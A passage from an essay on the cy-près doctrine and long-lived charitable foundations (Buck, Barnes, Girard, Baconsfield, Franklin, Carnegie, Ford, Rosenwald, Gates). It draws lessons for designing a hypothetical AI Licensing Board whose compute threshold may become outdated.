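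In 1960, Parliament let courts redirect a gift whose purpose had stopped being a "suitable and effective" use of the money, judged by the spirit of the gift. In 2006, it required them to consider current social and economic circumstances too. Both are now among the "appropriate considerations" in Part 6 of the Charities Act 2011, whose current text is *Cy-près powers and assistance and supervision of charities by court and Commission* (2022). A judge can now find that a purpose has failed even if it is still possible to carry out, for example because other people already provide for it. If a gift has already taken effect, the heirs generally have no claim, so general charitable intent matters mainly when a gift fails at the outset.

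The Act deals separately with how to choose a new purpose. The court or the Charity Commission must consider the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to the original purposes, and the need for purposes that are suitable and effective now. Lewison explains that none of these automatically outranks the others. The spirit of a gift is the basic intention behind it, which a judge can work out from the whole deed and the circumstances in which the donor signed it.

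The National Fund case shows that courts still give weight to a founder's idea. The fund was worth about £600 million when the judge had to choose its new purpose. The trustee wanted to turn it into a grant-making charity for the whole United Kingdom, while the attorney general wanted to put it towards the national debt at once. That would save £5.6 million a year in interest, enough to raise spending on each primary school pupil by £1.19. The trial judge chose the debt, and the Court of Appeal upheld him in 2023. Farrer's deed had allowed the trustees to pay part of the debt early in a national emergency, so the attorney general's plan at least used the money in a way Farrer had considered. Lewison accepted that a grant-making fund could do "real good", but he wrote that the court "does not have a free hand". It must choose a purpose that suits the particular gift, rather than look for the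 best use of £600 million.

### The Licensing Board as a charity

Suppose a donor rather than a legislature had founded the Licensing Board in 2026, as a charitable trust. It has an endowment instead of fees, and developers accept its licences voluntarily, since a charity can't compel them. Its deed copies the statute's wording, with the aim and the threshold in one sentence. The table gives a court's likely answers if the trustees asked it in 2040 to redirect the money.

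| Situation in 2040 | Uniform Trust Code | Charities Act 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Many dangerous models need far less than 10²⁶ operations, but larger runs continue | Doubtful, because licensing is still possible and not clearly wasteful | Yes, because licensing is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money |
| The state now licenses every dangerous model | Probably, as wasteful | Yes, because the state adequately provides for the purpose |
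| The endowment earns far more than licensing costs | Yes for the surplus, as wasteful | Yes for the surplus |
| AI can no longer cause catastrophic harm | Yes, as impossible | Yes, because the purpose is fulfilled as far as it can be |

American and English law differ most over the outdated threshold, the most likely problem. An American judge would start from the fact that the trustees can still do exactly what the deed says. Gary's example of waste is a charity with too much money for its work, and a judge would have to read the word more broadly to cover work that does too little good. The trustees would do better to ask for deviation and argue that the figure is only a method. An English judge wouldn't need that argument. English trustees also have a legal duty to seek a new scheme when the case requires one, so they would risk a breach of trust if they just kept issuing certificates.

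The judge would then have to choose a replacement. The trustees might propose lowering the threshold to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, testing finished models before release, or making grants for any project that makes AI beneficial. The lower threshold looks closest to the deed, but an English court would probably reject it as unsuitable because it would cover almost anyone with a good chip. Broad grant-making resembles the plan that lost in the National Fund case. Testing finished models seems the most likely choice, since it keeps the Board's practice of checking dangerous systems before they can do harm.

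An American judge would have more discretion at this stage, because a new purpose only has to be consistent with the donor's charitable purposes. If the judge described those purposes as broadly as Gray described Jackson's, even the grants might qualify. The English test makes it easier for a body like this to start changing its purpose, but harder for it to move far from the founder's aim. That combination seems better suited to a fast-changing technology.

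### Where the doctrine stops

A charitable corporation usually owns its money outright, so judges have had to decide how far a doctrine made for trusts applies to it. A chapter on Colorado law published by vLex reports that in *Estate of Vallery* a court extended cy-près to outright gifts with restrictions attached. Under that rule, if somebody gives a hospital money for a polio ward, a judge can redirect the money when polio disappears. It doesn't follow that the judge can rewrite the hospital's general purposes. The hospital's directors can normally change those by amending the charter, within limits set by law and the attorney general. This distinction matters for the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charitable corporation.

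In England, a court can approve a new scheme for a charity with a royal charter, but any part that conflicts with the charter can't take effect until the monarch amends the charter. *Cy-près powers and assistance and supervision of charities by court and Commission* lets a scheme replace some of the statutory provisions that govern certain charities. These rules apply only to charities, so they wouldn't help an ordinary regulator.

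Cy-près, set out in section 413, is the only one of the code's rules on changing and ending trusts by court order that doesn't apply to non-charitable purpose trusts, according to the Kansas Judicial Council's commentary. A judge may still adjust such a trust to unforeseen circumstances, but if its purpose becomes impossible, the trust ends. Money such a trust no longer needs normally goes back to the founder or the founder's successors. The code suggests a 21-year limit on enforcing these trusts, although states can choose another period. Delaware has its own statute for trusts like Anthropic's.

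This creates a bad incentive if a company has set up a trust to oversee itself. The heirs in Jackson's case gained from arguing that the purpose was finished, and the company would too. Its trust agreement should therefore specify what happens if the purpose or the methods fail, and give that decision to someone other than the company.

Public agencies and treaty bodies have no equivalent of cy-près either. A court can interpret the Licensing Board's real statute, but it can't approve a new purpose because the old one has stopped working. Only the legislature, or the parties to a treaty, can do that, and they may not agree for years. If founders want the protection that charities get, they have to write the steps into the statute or treaty themselves. They would need to specify what evidence counts as failure, who must raise it, who gets a hearing, and how close the new purpose must be to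 the original.

However, they shouldn't copy all of the doctrine. When a judge redirects a charity, the money already belongs to the charity, and nobody outside it has to do anything new. Redirecting the Licensing Board from large training runs to finished models would impose duties on companies and researchers the original law didn't cover. A substitute clause can safely let a neutral body replace outdated methods within the Board's existing powers, but the legislature should have to vote on any new powers.

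## Contested rulings: the Buck, Barnes, Girard and Baconsfield trusts

Cy-près works smoothly when everyone agrees that a purpose has failed, but in four famous American disputes people disagreed. Judges had to decide whether to keep the founders' terms for a fortune reserved for one rich county, an art gallery in a suburb, a school for white boys and a park for white families.

### The Buck Trust

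Beryl Buck, a doctor's widow in Marin County, just north of San Francisco, died in 1975. She left most of her estate for "providing care for the needy in Marin County" and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. All five wills she had signed since 1961 contained the same restriction to Marin County, according to the legal scholar Dale (1987) in *The Buck Trust*. The San Francisco Foundation, which makes grants in Marin and four neighbouring counties, agreed to distribute the income.

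Buck's estate was mostly shares in Belridge, an oil company. *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998) puts the gift at $7.6 million when she died, and the tax authorities later accepted a value of $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought Belridge for more than twenty times the tax valuation, which made the trust's shares worth $253 million. By the mid-1980s Marin was the second-richest county in the United States, and the Foundation was giving far more there than in its other four counties combined, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*.

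The Foundation's rules let it vary a donor's purpose without going to court, but only by unanimous vote. In January 1984 four members of its distribution committee voted for a change, two voted against and one abstained. The majority then asked a court to apply cy-près so that some of the income could go to the other four counties.

Their petition argued that the trust's growth, Marin's wealth and the greater needs nearby made the limit "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not claim that Marin's needs had been met. That would have been hard to defend, because a year earlier the Foundation's director had written that worthwhile applications from Marin exceeded the trust's income and would do so for at least five more years.

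John Simon, a Yale professor who advised the Foundation, made the best argument for a change. Foundations usually cover a wider area when they have more money to spend, and Mrs Buck's gift fitted that practice only at the size she had expected. Simon asked whether she would have wanted to share the extra money, a "posthumous surprise", with Marin's neighbours. Her lawyer and next-door neighbour, John Elliott Cook, answered that she would have kept the Marin limit whatever the trust was worth. He also recalled that the Bucks had thought the shares badly underpriced and had told him not to sell them, so she may have expected more growth than Simon supposed.

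The trial opened in February 1986, and Judge Homer Thompson soon excluded evidence about needs in the other counties. The Foundation still had to prove that its grants in Marin had been inefficient, so its staff had to testify against charities they had praised for years. The county's lawyers made them list every grant they considered inefficient, which people involved in the trial called the "hit list". The charities were furious. In July the Foundation gave up the petition and resigned as trustee, but a group of objectors continued to pursue it. Thompson rejected the petition in August. He held that neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy makes a purpose impracticable, and found that Mrs Buck had meant the money for Marin "irrespective of its value". The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees.

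A new Marin Community Foundation took over in 1987 and has since directed more than $1 billion to people in need, according to its *Our History*. Thompson also held hearings on 21 proposals for large projects that would benefit "all humankind". The Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund* attributed that phrase to Mrs Buck's will, but the clause that Dale reprints does not contain it. The clause limits where trustees may spend the money, but not who may benefit. One of the projects Thompson chose was a research centre on ageing, which could work in Marin and help people anywhere. The petitioners therefore got part of what they wanted through a careful reading of the will, without changing its purpose.

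### Whether a better use should be enough

Dale thinks the case settled less than its fame suggests. A 1979 memorandum for the Foundation warned that no American court had yet applied cy-près as liberally as such a petition would require. The Foundation's realistic hope was to persuade a higher court to change the law, but nobody appealed, so the ruling is only one trial judge's view.

Reformers who disliked the result helped get the word "wasteful" into the Uniform Trust Code in 2000. The petition would probably have failed even under that wording. The commentary to the 2003 Restatement of Trusts says that a merely "better use" of the money doesn't make the present use wasteful, and Marin still had more good applications than the trust could pay for.

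Supporters of an efficiency test point out that the public subsidizes charitable gifts through tax relief, and so has some claim to good value. But the test has no obvious limit. Some other charity could nearly always do more good with the same money, so trustees could ask to redirect almost any gift. Trustees might also be poor judges of where money does the most good. The San Francisco Foundation, for example, was comparing Marin with four counties where it wanted to spend more.

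Opponents also share the Victorian fear that redirecting gifts will discourage donors. Dale knew of no data on this, and suggested checking whether British giving fell after Parliament relaxed the law in 1960. The community foundations seem to have taken the fear seriously. In November 1986 they ran an advertisement promising that a gift would always carry out its original purpose, without mentioning that many of them had the power to change that purpose.

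A narrower argument about efficiency is that a trust costs too much to run. Pennsylvania law lets a judge end a charitable trust whose burdens are unreasonably out of proportion to its benefits. A foundation asked a court to end a perpetual trust and hand over the money, but the court refused, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 2024 (LexBlog, *In re Tr. B Under Agreement of Richard H. Wells*). Ordinary bank fees and a 1.39% tax on investment income were not enough to justify ending the trust, according to Nonprofit Issues' *Court Affirms Trial Court Decision Denying Termination of Charitable Trust*. The trial judge had never weighed the costs against the benefits, and had looked only at the founder's wish for the trust to last for ever, according to a separate opinion in the Supreme Court. That criticism seems right, because a judge can compare a trust's costs with what it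 achieves for its own purpose without deciding which purposes are best.

The Licensing Board could face both kinds of argument. Suppose its economists calculate that its budget would save more lives if the government spent it on preventing pandemics. They may be correct, but the Board's purpose would not have failed, and the legislature should decide whether to move the money. Suppose instead they calculate that testing finished models would prevent more AI disasters than licensing training runs. Both are means to the Board's existing purpose, so the inefficiency of licensing would be a good reason to change the means, but it wouldn't prove that the purpose had failed.

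The "hit list" is also a warning about procedure. If officials can change an outdated rule only by going to court and attacking their own record, they will probably delay the change. A review at fixed intervals would let the Board's staff admit that a threshold had stopped working without having to call their earlier work a mistake.

### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes made his fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on modern art. In 1922 he set up a foundation in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, where students learned his method of looking at pictures. He hung old masters, modern paintings and household tools together to show similarities between them. His trust deed required that, after he and his wife died, the paintings "shall remain in exactly the places they are".

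Like the Licensing Board's statute, the Barnes Foundation's purpose clause states its aim and means in one sentence. According to the text Goldman quotes in *Just What the Doctor Ordered?*, the foundation is to promote education and the appreciation of fine art, and "for this purpose" to maintain a gallery in Lower Merion.

Barnes endowed the foundation with $6 million and left it another $10 million when he died in 1951, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Importance of Place* (2006). His restrictions on how trustees could invest the money, and decades of lawsuits, shrank the endowment, while local zoning rules limited the number of visitors. In 2002 the trustees asked a court to let them move the gallery to the centre of Philadelphia. Pew and two other foundations had offered to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved and the board grew from five members to fifteen.

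Judge Stanley Ott allowed the larger board in January 2004 but was not yet convinced that the gallery had to move. He told the trustees to find out whether they could raise $50 million by selling land and works of art that did not hang in the gallery. He also criticised the attorney general, the one party with the authority to demand information about alternatives, for "cheering on" the trustees' witnesses. In December he approved the move under deviation, which meant treating the gallery's location as a method and not as part of the purpose. Ott found that the plan was the least drastic change that would preserve the foundation, although he doubted that it could meet its fundraising targets. He wrote that "nothing could surprise us", recalling that the foundation had earlier insisted it would never try to move.

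Commentators disagreed about whether Barnes's purpose had survived the move. Goldman admitted he wanted the gallery in Philadelphia, an eighth of a mile from his apartment. But he thought Barnes would probably have preferred it to stay in Lower Merion, and that Pennsylvania's judges were changing trusts more freely than their own law allowed. In his view, the ruling let the trustees turn a unique institution into an ordinary, if spectacular, museum. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle* defended Ott, arguing that nobody had asked him to change the foundation's mission and that he had quoted its educational purpose on the first page of his opinion. The disagreement is largely the level-of-generality problem again. The move served art education but ended Barnes's particular school in its particular place, so whether his purpose survived depends on which of these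 it was.

Critics also claimed that the trustees could have avoided the financial distress. ArtsJournal (2008) argued that they had not tried hard enough to make the Lower Merion site financially viable because they were eager to leave. It cited their failure to enlarge the board when Ott first let them, although new members could have brought in money. A group of students argued in a brief, described by Broad Street Review, that the trustees had not seriously considered charging more for admission or admitting more visitors, or tried seriously to raise funds. Broad Street Review also reported that the state had allocated money for the Barnes, equal to about two-thirds of the projected cost of the move, and that Ott learned of it only in 2006.

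Kimberly Camp, the foundation's former chief executive, later wrote that it had a cash surplus and no debt when it filed the petition, and that talk of bankruptcy had made the rescue "so much more gallant" (Los Angeles Times, *Ex-Barnes Foundation CEO*, 2012). Her account helped the critics' case, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an institution without debt can still be spending more than it can earn in the long run, and Camp herself supported the move. Art Law Report (2012) noted that whether her statement contradicted the foundation's case was a separate question, which probably only the attorney general had standing to raise.

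The hidden allocation is more troubling. The money may have been available only for a building in Philadelphia, but Ott was looking for the least drastic solution and should have had the chance to ask whether it could be used elsewhere.

Goldman noticed a problem that would remain even if every figure in the petition were accurate. If the donors had not required a move, the trustees probably would not have asked for one, and a judge would almost certainly have refused if they had. By making their money conditional on the move, the donors created much of the necessity for it and set the choice between moving and continued poverty that the trustees could then present to the court.

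Ott ruled in 2008 that neither a citizens' group nor the county had the right to reopen the case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move* (2008). He again refused to reopen it in 2011. The new museum opened in 2012 with the paintings in their old arrangements. A court later loosened the trust's terms further by allowing the foundation to lend works, apparently without giving any opponent standing, according to ARCS's *The Barnes Foundation can lend its artwork, court rules*.

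The Licensing Board would be vulnerable to the same kind of offer. Suppose its fee income falls because developers have learned to train powerful models below the threshold. A group of developers offers to pay for a modern testing centre if the Board stops making unannounced inspections, and the Board's managers tell the legislature it can't survive without the money. The legislature should ask how the shortage arose, who benefits from the proposal, and whether anyone has offered help on other terms. It should also pay someone independent to argue against the change. Ott tried to do this himself, but a judge can only question the evidence the parties bring.

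### Girard College

Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker, died in 1831 and left the city a fortune in his will to build and run a boarding school for poor white boys who had lost their fathers. In 1954, the school's board, which was appointed under state law, refused to admit two Black boys, William Foust and Robert Felder, because of the will.

Pennsylvania's courts supported the board, but in 1957 the US Supreme Court held that the board was an agency of the state, which could not discriminate by race even when acting as a trustee. The local court then replaced the board with private citizens, who kept the rule, and the state's highest court approved. In 1965 protesters picketed the school for seven months, and Martin Luther King spoke to them there. A federal appeals court ended the exclusion in 1968, holding that Pennsylvania had involved itself in discrimination by choosing new trustees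 who would continue it. The first Black pupils entered the school that September.

Girard's purpose had not failed in any of the usual ways. Philadelphia still had many poor white boys, and the school had the money to educate them and trustees willing to do so. The whites-only restriction had to end because it was unjust, and courts ended it under the Constitution rather than under the rules for deciding when a charity's purpose has failed.

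An oversight body's instrument could contain an equally wrong rule. The Licensing Board's statute might bar anyone born in a rival country from working on licensed models, because legislators in 2026 feared spies. The Board could keep enforcing the rule for decades, even after most people had come to see it as discrimination. A clause that allowed changes only when the Board's methods stopped working would never apply, because the rule would still work as written. Legislators therefore need to be able to revise unjust rules as well as useless ones. A body's general legal duties should also bind whoever takes over its work. Otherwise the government could escape those duties by moving licensing to a private company, much as Pennsylvania escaped its own by changing the trustees.

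### Baconsfield

In his 1911 will, United States senator Augustus Bacon left land to his home city of Macon, Georgia, for a park. He reserved the park for "the white women, white girls, white boys and white children" of Macon and put it under seven white managers. He wrote that he had only kind feelings towards Black people but that the races should not share recreation grounds.

The city spent about $46,000 to buy out the people who still had rights to the land, and in the 1930s a federal jobs programme turned what the park superintendent called a "wilderness" into a park. The city later let Black residents in because it thought a public park could not legally exclude them. Some of the managers then sued to replace the city with private trustees. A Georgia court allowed this, much as Pennsylvania's court had with Girard's school, but in 1966 the US Supreme Court held that the park remained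 public whoever owned it and could not be segregated.

Girard's school stayed open after losing its restriction, but Baconsfield did not. Bacon's heirs claimed the land, arguing that the trust had failed. Black residents and Georgia's attorney general asked the state courts to use cy-près to strike out the racial limit and keep the park for everyone. The courts found that segregation was essential to Bacon's plan and that he had no wider charitable intent, so they refused, and the land went to the heirs.

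The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result by five votes to two in *Evans v. Abney* (1970). Justice Black wrote that the Georgia judges had applied ordinary trust law without racial bias, and had in effect concluded that Bacon would rather have no park than an integrated one. He relied on the will's provision that the land should "under no circumstances" serve any other use. Losing such trusts, he wrote, was "part of the price we pay" for letting people control their property after they die.

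The residents' lawyer had told the U.S. Supreme Court at the hearing that no one could know what Bacon would have wanted, since he had never imagined the situation. Justice Douglas, dissenting, argued that giving the land to the heirs departed from the will at least as much as opening the park to everyone would. Bacon had wanted the land used by the public and had forbidden anyone to sell it. The heirs' ownership wouldn't keep the races apart either, because any theatre or restaurant built there would have to serve everyone. Douglas's argument seems the stronger one. A judge who described purposes as broadly as Gray did in Jackson's case could have found that Bacon wanted to give Macon a park.

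Justice Brennan dissented on constitutional grounds. Georgia had passed a law in 1905 that expressly allowed parks for one race, and he thought the state was now closing a public park only because it could no longer be segregated. Citing the Girard rulings, he argued that a racial restriction meant to bind a public body should have no effect, so it should not trigger the land's return to the heirs. The site is now a strip mall, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day Jan 26, 1970*.

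Bacon's will didn't say what should happen if the trust failed, so judges had to guess, and their guess benefited his heirs. A clause covering failure can also be too vague, as Mrs Buck's and Barnes's were. Mrs Buck's will let a court choose other charities if her purposes "cannot, at any time, be accomplished", but her lawyers had added this to secure a tax deduction, and it didn't say whether a huge surplus counted. Barnes provided that if the trust became impossible to run, its property should support a similar purpose at an existing institution in Philadelphia or its suburbs. Camp relied on this clause to defend the move, according to Philadelphia Magazine's *Ex-Boss Says That The Barnes Wasn’t Bankrupt*. But a new gallery for the same foundation isn't an existing institution, and a shortage of money doesn't make a trust impossible to run when its trustees own land and art they could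 sell.

For the Licensing Board, the equivalent event might be a court ruling that licences for training AI violate the constitution. If the Board's statute didn't say what should happen next, developers could argue, like Bacon's heirs, that the founders wanted this scheme or nothing, and that the Board's other powers should end too. Many statutes guard against this with a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force when a judge strikes down one part. The Board's statute should also confirm that inspectors can still demand records, and name a public institution, not the developers, to receive the Board's money and files if it has to close.

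## What long-lived foundations did with their founders' purposes

Most founders' terms never come before a judge, so what happens to them depends on the trustees and how much discretion the founder gave them. Benjamin Franklin set rules for his two loan funds that were to last two hundred years, specifying whom the managers should lend to, how much, and at what interest. Andrew Carnegie told his trustees to use their own judgment, and Julius Rosenwald told his to spend everything and close.

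### Franklin's loans to young tradesmen

Franklin had set up as a printer with loans from two friends, and he wanted to help others in the same way. His *Codicil to his Will*, written in 1789, the year before he died, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen. A borrower had to be married, under 25 and trained as an apprentice in the town, and two respectable citizens had to guarantee his debt. He could borrow between £15 and £60 at 5% interest and had to repay a tenth of the loan each year, which the managers would then lend to somebody else. The managers would work unpaid. In Boston they were the town's elected officials and the ministers of the oldest church in each of three denominations.

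At 5% a year, £1,000 grows to about £131,000 in a century. Franklin told each city to spend £100,000 of that on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years, after which it would amount to £4,061,000. The city and the state could then divide the money and spend it as they liked, "not presuming to carry my views farther". He admitted that the plan might be a "vain fancy", but he trusted that people would find ways around unforeseen difficulties.

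In Boston, lending dwindled while the fund still had money to lend. Nearly the whole fund was out on loan in the first few years, but less than 6% was by 1836 and less than 1% by 1866, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960). The last loan of the original kind was made in about 1886. The court attributed the drop to the difficulty of finding guarantors, changes in the economy and the decline of apprenticeship.

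An 1836 letter from the fund's treasurer, reprinted in Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, shows why guarantors became scarce. Guarantors had had to repay all or part of at least 50 of the 91 loans made since 1811, so people had grown reluctant to sign. By then the fund was making about one loan a year. The treasurer had put most of the money with an insurance company, where it earned about 5⅓%, slightly more than Franklin allowed him to charge a tradesman. A manager who wanted the fund to grow therefore had little reason to look for borrowers, rather like the managers of Mullanphy's fund who stopped meeting the trains.

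Philadelphia kept its money lent out but often failed to collect it. A city committee reported in 1837 that 112 men held loans from the fund, 109 of whom had broken the terms. Nineteen had never repaid anything, although some of their accounts had been open for up to 34 years. Fifty-eight of the debts might have been too old to enforce.

The table compares Franklin's forecast for each city with what the funds reached.

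| | Forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | £131,000 (about $640,000) | About $383,000 | About $100,000 |
| After 200 years | £4,061,000 (about $18 million) | $4.6 million | About $2 million |

Small annual shortfalls explain much of the gap. Vierling (1923), in *The Franklin Trust*, calculated that Boston's fund grew at 4.46% a year in its first century instead of 5%, which left it 40% below the forecast. For the second century, Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, reports that the two funds reached a combined $6.5 million, compared with the $36 million Franklin expected. The historian Whitfield Bell told Butterfield (1990), in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*, that the original £2,000 might have bought as much in 1790 as $1 million would two centuries later. On that rough estimate, the money had grown about six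 and a half times after inflation, on top of what the cities took out at the centenary.

By the 1950s the fund had paid for a technical school in Boston, and the school's managers wanted the rest of the money. The legislature passed an act in 1958 to end the trust early if the judges agreed. The managers argued that Franklin's only purpose had been to make loans, and that no modified version of the scheme was workable. In 1960 the judges refused to end the trust because Franklin had also wanted to leave something to the people of 1891 and 1991, and that part of his plan still worked.

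The managers were also wrong about the loans, because young people still needed credit. According to HistoryNet, the trusts lent nearly $3.5 million to 1,749 young people, most of them poor, for academic or technical study between 1962 and 1976. When Boston's term ended in June 1991, about three quarters of its $4.6 million was out on loan, judging by the accounts in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993). The married apprentices with two guarantors for whom Franklin wrote his terms had disappeared, and for about three quarters of a century nobody adjusted the terms to suit anyone else. Franklin had expected somebody to find practical solutions, but he hadn't said whose job it was. The balance kept rising, so anyone who judged the Boston fund by its accounts would have thought it was doing well. A Licensing Board could likewise have a healthy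 fee income while doing little of the work it was set up to do.

In 1990 Philadelphia was free to spend its share of Benjamin Franklin's bequest on anything, and the mayor first planned a concert with the singer Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, he appointed a panel, which recommended grants for school leavers who wanted to learn a trade. The panel's members had no obligation to follow Benjamin Franklin's aim, but they returned to it because they still thought it was a good one.

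### Carnegie, Rockefeller and trustees free to change course

Andrew Carnegie admired Franklin's fund enough to match its gift to the Boston school exactly (History News Network, *After His Bequest to Boost the Laboring Class*), but he didn't copy Franklin's instructions. In 1911 he set up the Carnegie Corporation of New York to advance and spread knowledge, and he eventually endowed it with $135 million. In his letter accompanying the first $25 million (*Deed of Gift*, 1911), he told the trustees that conditions inevitably change and that no wise man would bind them forever to particular causes. He said they could change policy whenever they thought it necessary or desirable, and would best conform to his wishes "by using their own judgment".

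They were slow to use this freedom. Presidents of five older Carnegie institutions had seats on the board, and for some years the money went where Carnegie himself had tended to give, to those institutions, to colleges, and until 1917 to public libraries and church organs, according to *Carnegie Corporation of New York* (2019). Later trustees departed much further from his habits. They paid for Gunnar Myrdal's study of American race relations, *An American Dilemma* (1944), and helped start the children's programme *Sesame Street*. They also paid for an inquiry into white poverty in South Africa, published in 1932, which some historians say helped prepare the way for apartheid.

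Carnegie had authorised his trustees to change causes and they did so openly, so none of this was drift. But because all three projects could pass as advancing knowledge, his wording didn't help the trustees tell a good project from a harmful one. It let them adapt easily, and how well they adapted depended entirely on who was on the board.

The Rockefeller Foundation has an even broader purpose. New York State chartered it in 1913 to promote "the well-being of mankind throughout the world", and its trustees have paid for campaigns against hookworm, a yellow fever vaccine and research into higher-yielding crops. In 2020 the foundation pledged to sell its fossil fuel investments, although John D. Rockefeller had made his fortune in oil. The charter is too broad to settle whether that pledge betrayed his purpose or served it.

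Rockefeller had first asked Congress for a charter. To win support, his advisers accepted a clause that would have let a panel including the president, the chief justice and several university presidents veto new trustees. The Senate never passed the bill, and the New York charter imposed no such check. Founders of an oversight body might reconsider that clause, because if nearly everything depends on the trustees' judgment, it makes sense for someone outside the board to have a say in who becomes a trustee.

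A foundation can survive without wide discretion. Carnegie's great-grandson, Thomson, reports in *Carnegie Family* that all but two of the foundations Carnegie left in 1919 are still thriving. The two exceptions were hero funds, which reward people who risk their lives to save others. The German fund closed in 1937, and the French one chose in 2011 to close and put its endowment into a scholarship. But the hero funds in other countries have survived with the same narrow purpose. People still rescue strangers from fires, and the funds can reward them whatever their age, trade or marital status. Franklin's purpose was no narrower, but he also fixed the means, limiting his help to married apprentices under 25.

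Carnegie took a different approach with his endowment for international peace, which he founded in 1910 to hasten the abolition of war. Once nations had given up war, he wrote, the trustees should consider "the next most degrading remaining evil" and work against it. The instruction looks hopelessly optimistic now, but it is well drafted for a body that exists to end a danger, because it states when the first task will be over, who decides what comes next, and what kind of task that should be.

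### Henry Ford II's resignation

Carnegie's trustees had a letter to point to, but the Ford Foundation's had much less guidance. Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, created the foundation in 1936 for "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes", and one historian cited by Cutlip thinks a steep rise in inheritance taxes the year before influenced its creation.

In December 1976 Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, resigned from the board after more than thirty years. "The foundation is a creature of capitalism", he told his fellow trustees, and he found it hard to see any recognition of this in its work. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* notes that the letter contained other complaints, some similar to recent criticism of overbearing donors, but that the press focused on this one. The foundation was already shrinking. Its trustees, including Ford, had considered closing it before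 deciding to cut its budget and staff nearly in half over four years, according to Stars and Stripes (1977).

Conservative writers have treated the letter ever since as proof that professional staff can take a foundation away from its founders. Joel Fleishman, a scholar of philanthropy, gives the best answer in an exchange published by HistPhil (2018). He argues that nobody could have departed from the donor's intent because it had never been firmly established. Henry Ford II himself had appointed the committee that drafted the foundation's mission, and he had played the leading part in choosing its senior officers.

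Fleishman seems right about intent. Edsel Ford's purpose clause doesn't mention capitalism, and a foundation can owe its money to an economic system without having a duty to promote it. Henry Ford II's letter makes more sense as a warning that it isn't prudent for an institution funded by corporate dividends to be indifferent to where they come from. The Ford Foundation has since adopted a similar view. Its essay about reconciling with the family quotes his phrase with approval and concedes that the quarrel hurt the foundation's reputation.

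People who judge whether a foundation stayed faithful usually have a stake in the answer. Philanthropy Daily lists Carnegie, Ford and two other donors as conservatives whose foundations liberals took over, and its writer knows of no case in the opposite direction. Carnegie hardly belongs on the list, given what he told his trustees. There may be no opposite cases, or their absence may reflect who has looked for betrayals. A foundation's own account isn't neutral either. The Licensing Board's critics will have similar stakes, and anyone who calls it unfaithful should have to say which words of the statute it has abandoned.

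### Founders who set a closing date

In 1928, Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, asked the trustees of his foundation to spend all of its money within 25 years of his death. The fund held over $20 million at the time, and is best known for helping to build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the segregated South. According to a JTA report, Rosenwald said nobody could predict what future generations would need because "times are changing so rapidly", and he thought they should provide for themselves.

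Rosenwald argued the case more fully in magazine articles the next year. One of his examples was Franklin, who had assumed that there would always be apprentices who needed loans. Rosenwald also worried that permanent organisations become bureaucratic and perfunctory, much as Turgot had said of hospital staff. He had already brought in trustees from outside the family and set term limits for everyone except himself, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund*. He died in 1932, and the trustees spent the last of the money in 1948, nine years before they had to.

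John M. Olin, who made chemicals and ammunition, set the same limit for nearly the opposite reason. He wanted to promote free enterprise and was troubled that other conservatives' foundations had become more liberal. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving* attributes his decision to Rosenwald's example and Henry Ford II's resignation. In the terms used for the Licensing Board, Olin was guarding against drift because he doubted his successors, while Rosenwald, who doubted his own foresight, was guarding against obsolescence. Olin chose trustees who shared his views and had them close the foundation while people he trusted were still in charge. It shut in 2005, 23 years after he died.

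Olin also feared tighter regulation of foundations, and wanted to spend his money in large amounts over a short period. His foundation's endowment peaked at $118 million, but it gave away about $20 million a year in its busiest period. A permanent foundation paying out 5% a year would have needed about $400 million to do the same. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*, which draws on experience inside the Olin Foundation, warns that staff with a deadline are tempted to focus on getting rid of the money rather than using it well.

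In May 2025, Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would close on 31 December 2045, mainly to speed up its work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Gates Foundation, the World’s Biggest Philanthropy, Announces Plans to Shutter* reports that the foundation's 2000 charter had set the closing for several decades after its founders' deaths, and that a later plan moved it to within 20 years of Gates's own death. Gates said he now believed the foundation could reach its goals sooner if it doubled its spending, to more than $200 billion over 20 years, and gave its partners more certainty. In the same announcement, quoted by GeekWire, he said there were "too many urgent problems to solve" for him to hold on to the money. Gates is still alive and can change the plan, whereas Rosenwald's trustees could not count on having their founder there to do so.

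American law lets founders decide how long their foundations will last. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the Senate rejected a proposal in 1969 to limit every foundation to 25 years, and Congress hasn't seriously considered such a limit since.

Gates's reasoning would suit a privately endowed institute that tests AI models. If its founders think the next twenty years will be the most dangerous, they should probably spend most of the money in those years rather than save it for a century. A closing date would suit the Licensing Board much less. When a foundation closes, another donor can take up its work, and the charities it supported have had years to prepare. If the Board closed while the danger remained, nobody else would have its powers, and developers would know in advance exactly how long they had to wait.

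### Foundations that have disappeared

A handful of famous cases can't show which design works best, so researchers have also surveyed larger numbers of foundations. A 2003 Urban Institute survey covered 850 private foundations, 70 of which planned to close. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Perpetuity or Spend-Down* reports that these 70 differed little from permanent foundations in their attitudes and practices. It argues that this is because a planned lifespan mostly reflects the values of the donors and trustees who choose it, and does little by itself to change how a foundation works.

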